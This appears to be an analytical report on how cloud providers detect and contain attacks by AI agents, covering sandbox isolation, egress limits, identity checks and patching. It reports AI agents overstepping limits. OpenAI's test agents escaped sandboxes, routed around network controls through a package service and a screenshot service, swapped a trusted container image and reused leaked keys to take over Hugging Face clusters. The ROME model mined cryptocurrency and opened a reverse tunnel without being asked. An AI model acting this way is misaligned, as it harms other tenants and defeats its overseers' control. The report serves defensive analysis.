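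These attacks succeeded or failed depending on how the systems were configured. Sygnia and Unit 42 both say the attacker needed no zero-day, and Clark calls the escape methods used on 29 May textbook ones. The attacker Unit 42 describes tried to plant backdoors in the victim's infrastructure code, but the victim's rules for changing that code prevented it. At Perplexity, the agent disguised a forbidden address in several ways, but the same check caught every attempt, and the agent gained nothing from two more weeks of trying.

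Skill mattered less, although Morin thinks that few human attackers have the expertise to get from a container to a cluster's secrets. If so, agents let more people use a familiar but specialised technique. Agents are also good at recovering from mistakes. In the ransomware attack that Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, the agent found the cause of a failed login and sent a corrected program within 31 seconds.

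The claims about speed need more care. The "weeks" in the Sygnia and Unit 42 cases are investigators' estimates, with no matching human attack to compare them with. Eight minutes is not clearly faster than earlier attacks either, since Sysdig had concluded in 2023 that the average cloud attack took ten minutes or less. The cost of attacking each new victim has probably changed more than the speed. Clark points out that an attacker using scripts has to spend engineering time adapting them to a new target, whereas an agent's operator pays only for the model's computation. It then becomes worthwhile to try exploiting mistakes that attackers once overlooked for lack of time.

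### Patching and detection

These cases are weaker evidence about **assumption 2** than their timings suggest, because the assumption concerns providers' hosts and the marimo flaw was in software that users ran themselves. The interval of 9 hours and 41 minutes is still a useful guide to how fast attackers move, though the attacker in that case seems to have been a person. A provider with a comparable flaw could meet Modal's 24-hour deadline for critical vulnerabilities and still be too late.

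The database attack came 32 days after the flaw was disclosed and the container escape came 51 days after, so even a slow attacker would have had time to break in. According to GCVE (2026), the US government had added the flaw to its public list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, before either attack. The only relevant observation at the host level is mildly encouraging, since the agent of 29 May looked for Copy Fail about a month after its disclosure and could not use it. If the target was a decoy, though, that reflects how Sysdig had built it rather than how quickly providers patch.

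The evidence supports the first half of **Assumption 4** better than the second. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked agents that used standard tools but left distinct traces, and Google found that such tools give up stealth for speed. The Perplexity agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, which hardly resembles ordinary use. But the attacker spread the work over more than 40 throwaway accounts and about 290 relay addresses, so no single account showed all of it. The agent of 10 May sent 12 requests to AWS from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, each with a valid key. A provider that judges each account or address separately could miss both patterns.

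Recognising an attack afterwards is also easier than stopping it. In the eight-minute case, the attacker held administrator rights for more than an hour and a half before losing access. The victim in Sygnia's case had three days to stop the attack but still faced extortion, largely because it was not monitoring its systems closely enough. Perplexity stopped its attacker before any harm was done, although its first alert, on 2 November, came at least five days after the attacker created the first accounts.

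This record probably makes detection look worse than it is. Victims call in firms like Sygnia and Unit 42 after something has gone wrong, and a provider that closes a hostile account in its first hour rarely publishes a case study.

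## How providers detect and stop abusive accounts

A provider has several chances to stop a hostile account between sign-up and the last unpaid bill. Each one depends on an assumption about who holds the account, and these assumptions are not very consistent. The provider treats the holder as a suspect at sign-up, but when an alarm goes off later, it mostly treats the holder as a careless customer or the victim of a break-in and asks them for help.

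### From sign-up to suspension

Sign-up checks are strictest for free computing. According to Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking*, providers use CAPTCHA puzzles and ask even non-paying users for a credit card. CAPTCHAs rely on programs being unable to pass for people, and card checks rely on the card belonging to whoever entered the number.

Providers then limit what a new account can spend or run, sometimes for months. These limits work against an impatient holder with only a few accounts, but an agent can wait and can manage many accounts at once.

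Once code is running, the provider depends on automated signals. Google Cloud documents an alert for customers' AI agents that fires when a process inside a container runs a known container-escape tool. Google rates the alert as high severity and advises the customer to identify the program, look for other alerts from the same time, read the agent's logs and plan a response. These steps are sensible if somebody has misled the agent or if it has exceeded its task, but they don't help if the customer is the attacker. Google presumably has other alerts that it doesn't publish. The documented alert also depends on recognising a particular program, and an agent can write a new one.

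Victims and researchers can also report abuse. A report is useful only if the outsider can see the harm and trace it to the right provider, which can be hard. In July, for example, Hugging Face couldn't trace its attackers to OpenAI.

A human reviewer then has to decide whether the activity is abuse, a mistake or authorised testing. Reviewers often need the account holder's explanation, so this stage works best when the holder is honest or lies unconvincingly. Language models can easily write plausible explanations. Reviewers also make mistakes when nobody is lying to them, as OpenAI's staff did when they let its tests continue after the June alert.

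Suspending an account works only if losing it hurts the owner. Suspension is a disaster for a company that runs its whole business on one platform, but a small, routine loss for someone with a thousand free accounts. The provider therefore also has to trace linked accounts, usually through something they share, such as a payment card, an internet address or a piece of code. The Perplexity attacker's throwaway accounts and relay addresses show that two accounts with the same owner can have very little in common.

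### Mining on free computing

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-measured form of cloud abuse. A miner runs calculations to earn new coins. The coins are usually worth less than the cost of renting the machine, so mining on a cloud is profitable mainly when someone else pays for the machine.

Google's first *Threat Horizons* report, published in November 2021, described 50 recently compromised customer machines. Attackers had used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency. In 58% of cases the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, and Google concluded that the attackers had scripted these steps and that a person could hardly have intervened. So some attacks were too fast for human review even before AI agents. Sign-up checks could not have caught these attacks, because the accounts belonged to real customers.

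Free accounts more directly test assumption 5, that an account costs its holder something and leads to a person who can be deterred. In October 2022 Sysdig found a group running cryptocurrency miners on free accounts at several software build and test services. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) named the operation PURPLEURCHIN and called the technique freejacking. TechTarget reported that Sysdig counted more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. Sysdig estimated that each account cost its provider $15 a month on GitHub and $7 to $10 elsewhere, according to Vumetric's *Purpleurchin cryptocurrency miners spotted scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts* (2022). At those rates, the accounts would have cost the providers about $21,000 to $29,000 a month in total.

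That turned out to be a small part of the operation. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, published in January 2023, traced the same group back to August 2019 and identified more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. Sysdig had first found about 2% as many Heroku accounts, though the counts aren't directly comparable because Sysdig saw accounts in use and Unit 42 counted all accounts ever created. At $7 to $10 per account for a single month, 130,000 accounts would have cost providers roughly $0.9 million to $1.3 million. The real loss could be well below that, because many accounts may have lasted only days.

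At its peak, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. If reviewing each account took five minutes, GitHub would have needed 15 to 25 people working without a break to keep up with this one group. Ordinary scripts were enough to create accounts at this rate, and Unit 42 doesn't mention a language model.

The group also used paid services and left the bills unpaid. Unit 42 thinks the group gave invented or stolen card details. One of the largest debts the investigators found was only $190, but they suspect there were bigger ones elsewhere. A spending limit capped the loss on each account, but the group used each account until the time or balance ran out and then moved to another.

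Publicity didn't stop the group, since Unit 42 puts the peak of account creation in November 2022, after Sysdig published its findings on 25 October. Unit 42 describes the group as based in South Africa but reports no arrest. Withdrawing the free computing did work. Heroku had announced in August 2022 that it would end its free plans on 28 November, and it blamed the effort of managing fraud and abuse, though it didn't name any group. A year earlier, GitLab had begun to require a payment card from new free users who wanted to run jobs on its machines, and Docker had limited its automatic builds to paying customers because of miners.

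Students and hobbyists therefore bore much of the burden. For free accounts, assumption 5 was false well before anyone had an AI agent to run them, and the providers that stopped offering free computing in effect conceded this. An agent would mainly reduce maintenance. When a provider changes its sign-up form, a script breaks and somebody has to repair it, which an agent could probably do by itself.

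### A model that mined without being asked

The best-known case of mining by an AI model involved no criminal. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a model for programming and other work with tools. The training included reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. ROME ran its code in sandboxes on Alibaba Cloud.

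Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated it as an ordinary incident, either a break-in or misconfigured limits on outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the model had started the actions that caused it. In one episode, the model had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, using a type of connection that lets the outside computer get back in past a firewall. It had also used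 some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. None of the task prompts included instructions to do either, and the tasks didn't require it.

The matching times are good evidence that the model's own actions caused the traffic. However, the paper doesn't report how many episodes involved mining, how much computing the team lost or who would have received the coins. The recipient matters because a miner needs an address for its earnings. If the model had come across that address in a file or software package, that would suggest an explanation other than the model setting out to earn money. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but this is an interpretation that the logs don't establish.

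The case is partly encouraging for assumption 4, that abuse looks different from ordinary use and providers stop it before it does serious harm. A standard firewall detected the behaviour, even though nobody had designed it to watch a language model. However, only the network traffic exposed the model. Heavy GPU use would have looked normal there, because training keeps GPUs busy all day. The alerts also didn't show who was responsible. The researchers worked that out from training records, which a provider doesn't have for its customers.

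Assumption 5 did not help in this case. The account holders were easy to find, but they had no wish to mine cryptocurrency and were paying for the GPUs themselves. Suspending the account would have stopped the mining, but also the training. Threatening them with prosecution would have changed nothing, because they did not know what their model was doing.

### How fast providers respond

The large cloud providers tell the public where to report abuse, but none seems to publish how long they take to act on a report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the typical time is an hour or a week.

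Contracts give a rough idea of how quickly providers act. Google Cloud's standard terms have for years given customers 24 hours to correct a violation after Google asks them to, before Google may suspend the service, though it may suspend sooner in an emergency. This deadline doesn't measure Google's own speed, but it does show what pace the company thinks is reasonable when it believes the account holder is honest. One measured response time comes from OpenAI, which on 19 July took the first steps to stop its own tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after its alert.

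We can compare these times with two attacks already described, the copying of a database on 10 May 2026 and the takeover of Hugging Face's clusters in July. We assume, generously, that somebody notices each attack the moment it begins.

| Time from first hostile act to cut-off | Database copied in 69 minutes | Clusters taken in under 13 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | In time | In time |
| 5 hours 34 minutes, as at OpenAI | 4 hours 25 minutes too late | In time, with at most 7 hours 26 minutes to spare |
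| 24 hours, as in Google Cloud's terms | Nearly 23 hours too late | At least 11 hours too late |

The first row is more achievable than it looks. The May attacker paused for 48 minutes before using a stolen key, and cancelling the notebook's keys in that time would have saved the database. A person can do that if an alert reaches them at once and they have permission to act. Only an automatic response would have been quick enough against the attacker who became an administrator eight minutes after taking the first keys.

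The generous part of the example is the assumption that somebody notices immediately. At Hugging Face, most of the delay came before anyone responded.

A slow response can still help if it begins while the attacker is preparing. OpenAI's agents had their base on Modal at least 40 hours before they first ran commands on a Hugging Face worker. If somebody had reported the base at once, even a provider that allowed a full day for a reply could have closed it before the break-in. Apparently nobody reported it, and the agents might have found another base if it had been closed. But attackers who need accounts, tools and storage for stolen data have to set these up first, and this preparation may be the only part of a fast attack that a human reviewer can keep up with.

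A deadline of about a day makes sense for cryptocurrency mining. Sysdig estimates that a free account that mines for one more day costs its provider between 23 and 50 cents. The harm grows steadily and stops when the account closes. But suspending an account an hour after it copies a database doesn't undo the harm. Abuse teams that built their routines around miners and spammers have had little reason to try to respond within minutes.

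### Whether heavy use gives an attacker away

Defenders of the present system can argue that hundreds of agents running nonstop are very easy to notice. This argument has some merit, since the agents at Perplexity and OpenAI were far more conspicuous than a careful human attacker would have been.

The reply works best where heavy automated use is unusual, but such use is increasingly common on cloud platforms. Customers of serverless services can start a thousand copies of a program and stop them a minute later. Some customers rent these machines to run agents, so the provider sees bursts of generated code, failed commands and odd web requests from people who are doing nothing wrong. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same difficulty for websites. Agents now act for millions of people, and a website can identify only the service that runs an agent,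 not the user behind it. If one user in ten thousand is hostile, the website can either tolerate that user or block everyone who uses the service.

One remedy is to label each user. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that websites can now act against a single account behind a shared agent by using a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that identifies one user without revealing a name. A coalition whose members are unnamed is also taking the question of agent identity to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. Such labels should help when someone misuses a commercial agent whose operator is willing to cooperate, but a criminal who runs their own agent can omit the label or invent a new one for every request.

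An attacker can also spread its usage across many accounts. PURPLEURCHIN's total usage was enormous, but each of its accounts used only about as much as the free plan offered. The provider could see the total only by linking the accounts, and even the researchers who exposed the group missed most of them at first. AI agents are well suited to this approach because each copy can run at a modest pace from its own account and leave its results where the others will find them.

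Some attacks, like the side-channel experiments on Google Cloud and AWS, produce little that monitoring can detect. So the first half of assumption 4 holds for agents that flood a single target, but it gets weaker as the operator becomes more patient or has more accounts. The criminals Google investigated chose speed over stealth, but an operator who keeps getting caught may switch to stealth.

### Identity rules for cloud customers

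If accounts are too cheap and too anonymous, a government can require providers to find out who their customers are. Banks already do this under know-your-customer rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended a similar scheme for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train the most advanced AI models, so that the US government could spot emerging risks earlier and target its response to particular customers.

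On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It was acting on a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American machines. The rule would have required US providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. *Cloud Services Compliance*, by Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, lists what providers would have had to collect, including the customer's name, address, source of payment, email, phone number and internet addresses. The proposal also covered the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

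The government doesn't appear to have adopted or withdrawn the rule since proposing it. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, also records the rule as proposed and not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025.

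Most of the published objections came from industry, which would have had to pay for the checks. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the privacy and security of customers' personal and commercial information. The worry is fair, because a provider that holds identity records for all its foreign customers becomes a more attractive target. The provider would also have to check its domestic customers to some extent, since it can't know who is foreign until it asks.

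The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to first estimate the cost of an identity system to small businesses. A large provider can spread that cost over millions of accounts, while a small host might also lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't check identities.

Some of those who doubted the measures would work shared the government's aim. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF agreed that foreign attackers should not exploit American clouds but expected the measures to fail. Microsoft asked the department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. The Chamber thought programmes in which providers commit to good practice against abuse would do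 more than identity checks. The proposal's deadlines lend some support to the sceptics. Providers would have up to 30 days to drop a reseller that breaks the rules, according to Rapa and Evans in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, which is more than 50 times as long as the agents needed at Hugging Face.

A newer US rule binds some providers, but for a different purpose. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centres that rent advanced chips to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. US export controls had not previously barred such remote access, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at 12 million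 units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 NVIDIA H100 chips. An agent that wants a small machine as a base for attacks and a miner with free accounts both fall far below that threshold.

The cases from 2022 to 2026 suggest that the 2024 rule would have worked best against PURPLEURCHIN, a foreign group that constantly needed new accounts. An account is worth at most $10 a month to a miner, so opening one stops being worthwhile if it requires a convincing new identity that costs more than that. The rule is poorly suited to the later attacks, because OpenAI's agents and the criminal who attacked from inside a victim's cloud both worked through other people's accounts, whose holders could have passed an identity check. OpenAI is also an American company, so a rule about foreign customers would not have covered it.

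Stolen accounts therefore get around the second half of assumption 5 even where identity checks are strict, and strict checks may make stolen accounts more valuable to thieves. When a legitimate customer's agent exceeds its task, as ROME did, a verified identity still gives the provider someone to phone who can switch the agent off. The provider needs a number that a person answers even at the weekend, because that was when OpenAI's agents were moving through Hugging Face's clusters.

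## What stronger boundaries, network limits and faster patching achieve

Identity checks and suspensions target the account holder, so an agent using a stolen account gets past them. Stronger isolation, network limits and faster patching apply regardless of who the tenant is. All three have drawbacks, and the July intrusion gives some evidence of which would have helped.

### Less code within a tenant's reach

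To escape, a tenant needs a flaw in code that their program can reach, so a provider can lower the risk by reducing the amount of reachable code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, recorded which system calls five sandbox products made to the host's kernel while running the same two programs, a small one that printed a line of text and a large one that loaded a data-analysis library. Firecracker made 13 kinds of call for each program. gVisor made 33 kinds for the small program and 41 for the large one, and a runc container made 57 and 62.

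A system-call filter also limits what an attacker can do after taking over the sandbox software itself. Firecracker's filter allowed 55 system calls and gVisor's allowed 84. Daytona, the container product, had no filter because it ran its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's filter.

Reducing the code an agent can reach lowers *q* in the formula for repeated attempts. Because *q* is the chance that the boundary contains a flaw the agent can find and use, lowering it limits even an attacker who doesn't tire. But these measurements count routes into the host, not the flaws along them. PwnEscape went through the host's networking code, a route that every tenant needs.

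Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker as a starting point. Its agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but only froze the computer in the Firecracker test. The recommendation is sensible, though it rests on one short test. The firm also advises limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment each time. A time limit would have interrupted the 12-hour search that led to the agent's last escape. An attacker can get around the limit by keeping notes elsewhere and starting again, so it probably works better against a customer's own agent that has gone astray.

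OpenAI also chose microVMs, and on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, it required everything on its research container service to run in one. This would probably have hindered the two agents that took over the virtual machine beneath their sandbox on 9 July, although OpenAI has not said how they did it. It would have done less to stop the 19 July escape, which started in the container of Artifactory, the shared package service, rather than in a research sandbox. It also would not have kept the agents off the internet, because they reached it by making Artifactory fetch things for them.

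### What a microVM costs

In its 2020 paper on Firecracker, AWS reported that the monitor used about 3 MB of memory for each microVM, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, and that microVMs started in 100 to 150 milliseconds. Firecracker's weak point was disk performance.

A customer waits longer than that, because the guest's kernel and then the container have to start. Moore and Zenla (2025) timed the whole process in *Goldilocks Isolation*. An ordinary Docker container took 381 milliseconds, and one running on Edera, which gives each container its own kernel, took 740 milliseconds longer. Moore and Zenla work for the company that sells Edera.

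Providers can shorten the wait by restoring a saved copy of a machine that has already started, which *Aquifer* (2026) describes as the main remedy for slow starts. They can also keep a pool of machines ready, but *Nanvix* (2026) points out that the pool takes up memory that could otherwise serve tenants.

The best public figures on density, the number of sandboxes one machine can run, come from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which trains and tests agents in sandboxes. One of its platform's several units, with about 160 machines, runs some 3 million sandboxes a day. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports stable operation with 3,200 containers or 800 Firecracker microVMs on one machine. This four-to-one ratio overstates how much the stronger isolation of microVMs reduces density, because DeepSeek uses microVMs for different and perhaps heavier jobs,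 and neither figure is a hard limit. One machine that the company sampled for a day peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs.

The monitor uses too little memory to explain the gap. At 3 MB each, the monitors for 800 microVMs would need 2.4 GB, and DeepSeek's machines have about 1,600 GB on average. The waste comes instead from guests not automatically returning memory they have stopped using, and possibly from the host and the guest each keeping a copy of the same file in memory. This partly supports the complaint by gVisor's developers that microVMs waste memory.

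DeepSeek reduced the waste by letting microVMs share one copy of common files and by reclaiming idle memory. In its tests, reclaiming idle memory reduced memory use by 21.2%. A public provider might not want to share files this way, because memory shared between different customers gives a side-channel attacker more to measure.

MicroVMs can cost or save money, depending on what they replace. AWS used to run each task on Fargate, its container service, in a dedicated full virtual machine. AWS says that switching to Firecracker let it fit more tasks on its hardware while each kept its own kernel. A host that now runs plain containers would fit fewer tasks after switching to microVMs. Many platforms have accepted that loss for agents, and *Tide* (2026) describes microVMs as the usual choice where one host serves agents from many tenants.

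### The record of flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the flaws published in each isolation layer in the two years to 20 May 2026.

| Software | Published flaws | Flaws that could contribute to an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor, another microVM monitor | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun, a lightweight microVM monitor | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 |
| runc | 4 | 4 |
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Not classified |

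The small numbers make the microVMs look safer than they are. KVM, the hypervisor that Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor normally rely on, is part of Linux, so its flaws are counted in the bottom row. The count also ended before Januscape and the other hypervisor flaws of 2026 became public. Still, most of the 3,500 kernel flaws are much less useful to a tenant in a microVM, because exploiting one may give the tenant control of only the guest's kernel.

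libkrun's zero probably means that few people have looked. The researchers found no sign that its developers use fuzzing, an automated method that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Firecracker's public code had no fuzzer either, while gVisor and Linux have public ones that run continuously. gVisor's record of no escapes is therefore the more convincing one.

Firecracker's two flaws affected other operators more than AWS. One was the April error in optional PCI support. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the other, a flaw in the jailer, which is a companion program that confines Firecracker in case a tenant breaks out of the microVM. Under some conditions, the flaw let a user overwrite files on the host. AWS says its own services were safe because it already restricted access to the folder involved. Operators without this restriction had to upgrade or fix their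 permissions.

How a product packages a microVM can matter as much as the virtual machine monitor. By default, arrakis let programs inside the guest use nested virtualisation, the feature behind several of the 2026 escapes. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* lists two escapes in 2026 from Kata Containers, which runs each container in a light virtual machine. Both involved a helper program that shares files between the host and the guest.

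### The difficulty with GPUs

Firecracker stays small by leaving out features such as GPU support. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains that AWS dropped GPU support to save memory and start faster. A provider that wants GPUs in microVMs has to use a different monitor or add code to Firecracker, and extra code can introduce new flaws, as the optional PCI support did.

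DeepSeek's platform offers four kinds of sandbox. It runs short GPU jobs in containers that it creates in advance and reuses, and for light work several containers share a GPU. After each job, the platform cleans up on a "best-effort" basis. The containers run inside virtual machines, which limits the damage from an escape, and all the jobs belong to one company.

A public platform that copied this design would rely on the GPU driver and on that clean-up to isolate unrelated tenants from each other. gVisor only partly protects against driver flaws. Assigning a whole GPU to each tenant's virtual machine is still safer, but it gives up most of the savings from sharing.

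### Separate hardware and encrypted memory

A dedicated host serves only one tenant, so an attacker who escapes isolation finds no other tenant on the machine and cannot use a shared cache to read another tenant's keys. This is the only remedy here that protects against nearly all of the side-channel attacks tested on Google Cloud and AWS, and it works however clever the attacker is.

Dedicated hosts are too expensive for small customers. Moore and Zenla noted in early 2025 that a whole physical machine on EC2 cost more than $4 an hour, while the smallest shared one cost less than a cent. A large company that can keep the machine busy may pay little extra, but somebody running a notebook for an hour would pay for a server that is almost idle. Dedicated hosts also leave the control plane shared, and Azurescape showed that an escape can lead to other customers through it.

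Confidential computing leaves tenants on the same machine but encrypts each one's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read. The processor also signs a statement of what is running, which is the kind of attestation Kaiser wants. An agent that escaped to the host would find only encrypted data in its neighbours' memory.

Researchers broke several versions of this hardware in 2025. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025) defeated the memory encryption of Intel and AMD server processors with a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) attacked newer machines with less than $1,000 of equipment and extracted keys that sign the processor's statements. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine appear protected.

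Both attacks require physical access to the server, which a remote tenant doesn't have. They are a problem for customers who distrust the provider's staff and for any plan that treats attestation as final proof. *StackWarp* (2026) is more relevant to an escaped agent because it works through software. It let a hostile host tamper with protected virtual machines on AMD processors and recover secrets from them. Encrypted memory therefore needs patching, like other boundaries, and AMD has released fixes.

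Encryption does not stop an agent from crashing the host or attacking an outside company. It also prevents the provider from inspecting a hostile tenant's memory, which removes one way to investigate abuse.

### Limits that still hold after an escape

The July intrusion is unusually good evidence for egress limits, because one of them worked against an agent that had already broken through a boundary. On 9 July, an agent with full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox tried to reach the internet from that machine. OpenAI's outbound controls stopped it, and its control of the machine did not let it switch them off.

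The agent got around the network rules through Artifactory, which the rules had to allow. If a service on the approved list will fetch an address that a tenant supplies, the tenant can in effect reach whatever that service can reach. On the open internet, the agents similarly had a public screenshot service load pages for them, then read the results from the images.

A shared service can also carry an attack between sandboxes. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory with their own, so another container requesting the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any container ran the replacement. On 19 July, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to become administrators again. A fresh sandbox for each task doesn't help much if a shared service keeps data between tasks.

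OpenAI at first blocked all outbound traffic from its research containers and removed Artifactory from the service. Its longer-term design has separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster, and prevents a compromised program from changing either. Preventing those changes addresses another problem from 19 July, when agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

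OpenAI can deny all egress because it decides what its researchers need. A public platform that did the same would break many customers' programs, so Modal leaves it to customers to restrict untrusted code. Partial limits are also possible. For example, DeepSeek's researchers can let a sandbox use one public package site and block another. Such a rule greatly reduces what an agent can attack, provided the allowed site doesn't relay requests elsewhere.

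Hugging Face's clusters provided a rough comparison of narrow and broad credentials. One agent obtained a worker machine's temporary credentials, which let it read details of that machine and of its own container. The system refused its requests for wider lists and for the cluster's stored secrets. Other agents found a credential with administrator rights and took over several clusters. The agents had similar skills, and the cases differed mostly in what each credential allowed.

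The narrow credential protected Hugging Face only until someone found the broad one, which was likely with hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries. A provider therefore gains more from removing its few most powerful credentials than from slightly narrowing the permissions of all the others.

It can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. Cloud Native Now describes how Docker's sandbox product adds a password to an approved request after it has left the microVM. An agent inside can still misuse the access while it runs, but it cannot copy the password and use it later from another machine.

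### Finding flaws with AI before attackers do

AI developers now search widely used software for flaws and report them to its maintainers. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company lists what GPT-5.6-Cyber had found by August:

- over 400 flaws in a popular operating-system kernel that can lead to higher privileges
- three critical flaws in a popular database
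- at least five flaws in a mobile operating system
- two flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser

Google has fixed a high-severity flaw in the browser engine. OpenAI says it is working with others to repair flaws in the kernel, database and mobile system, but it doesn't name the products or say how many repairs are finished. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has also produced far more findings than published CVEs. The clearest success at the isolation layer is Anthropic's report of the April flaw in Firecracker, which AWS has repaired.

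So these programmes have produced many findings but, as far as the public can tell, far fewer fixes. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing and install it on every host. OVHcloud took 11 days to restart its fleet for Januscape. Even if it restarted continuously at that pace, it could restart the fleet at most 33 times a year, so 400 urgent kernel fixes would have to go out in batches of about 12. While a fix waits for its batch, it may already be visible in public source code, where an attacker's agent can study it.

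Stronger isolation reduces how often a provider must restart hosts to patch them. If tenants run in microVMs, many kernel flaws threaten only the guest's kernel, so the provider can limit host restarts to flaws in KVM and the few parts of the host that tenants can reach.

gVisor's developers have often released repairs quietly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that four of its flaws had fixes available between 165 and 458 days before anyone published a CVE. Operators who installed every release had protection long before the announcement. Those who waited for a security notice ran vulnerable software for months, and an agent reading the code changes could have worked out why.

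### Notifying staff within 30 minutes

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds worrying activity. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on tools to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

The new rule about pausing, under which uncertainty is a reason to stop, may be the most useful part. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders understood much of what the agents were doing and still let the tests continue.

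If notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, an attack would continue for an hour after detection. If monitoring had detected the 69-minute database theft in May immediately, this response would have stopped it nine minutes before it ended. The response would have come far too late to stop the attacker who became an administrator in eight minutes. OpenAI has not published how often it meets the target. Its monitors also read the models' written reasoning, which a cloud provider normally can't see.

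A provider would also be pausing a paying customer's business, perhaps because of a false alarm. It could start with a milder step, such as cutting off the account's outbound traffic while the program keeps running.

### Whether AI will favour defenders or leave small providers behind

Defenders have an advantage because repairing a flaw on a host removes it for every tenant there, while an attacker has to find a flaw that still works on the chosen host. Defenders can also search for flaws first, with the full source code, their own test machines and no need to hide. During the Januscape disclosure, for example, Google repaired its hosts without its customers having to do anything, so the repair didn't depend on their skill or attention.

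OpenAI says defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare" before attackers use the same abilities at scale. It has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells the models it recommends, but its own agents' behaviour in July makes the warning somewhat more credible.

The pessimistic argument is that a patch protects nobody until it reaches the host, and small providers depend on others to supply it. Users of Cozystack, a platform for running private clouds, were still waiting for a patched operating system when the Januscape vulnerability became public. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) says that they could only switch off nested virtualisation that day. A patched version came later.

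Some small products wait much longer, by choice or neglect. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer ones that included fixes for two serious flaws. The self-hosted version of E2B had stayed on one version of Firecracker for 399 days and lacked the April fix, though the flaw it repairs matters only where PCI support is on. E2B's hosted service may use a newer version, but outsiders can't check. Daytona, which has the weakest boundary of the five, had all the recent runc fixes because it gets them through Docker. A customer who chose by type of isolation alone could have picked the worse-patched product.

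Small providers may also find it harder to get the best models. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6-Cyber only to approved users. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, that model completed 95% and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. A small host can apply for access, but it also needs somebody who can judge the findings and install the fixes, and that person may already be responsible for all the host's other work.

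The optimists are probably right about the largest clouds, which employ kernel engineers and can patch running hosts. The evidence so far favours the pessimists on small providers, because the delays were in packaging and upgrading, and finding more flaws does not shorten those delays. A small provider can buy a finished microVM service from a larger company and leave the patching to it. If it instead runs its own microVMs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, it normally needs nested virtualisation and depends on the larger company to keep that feature patched.
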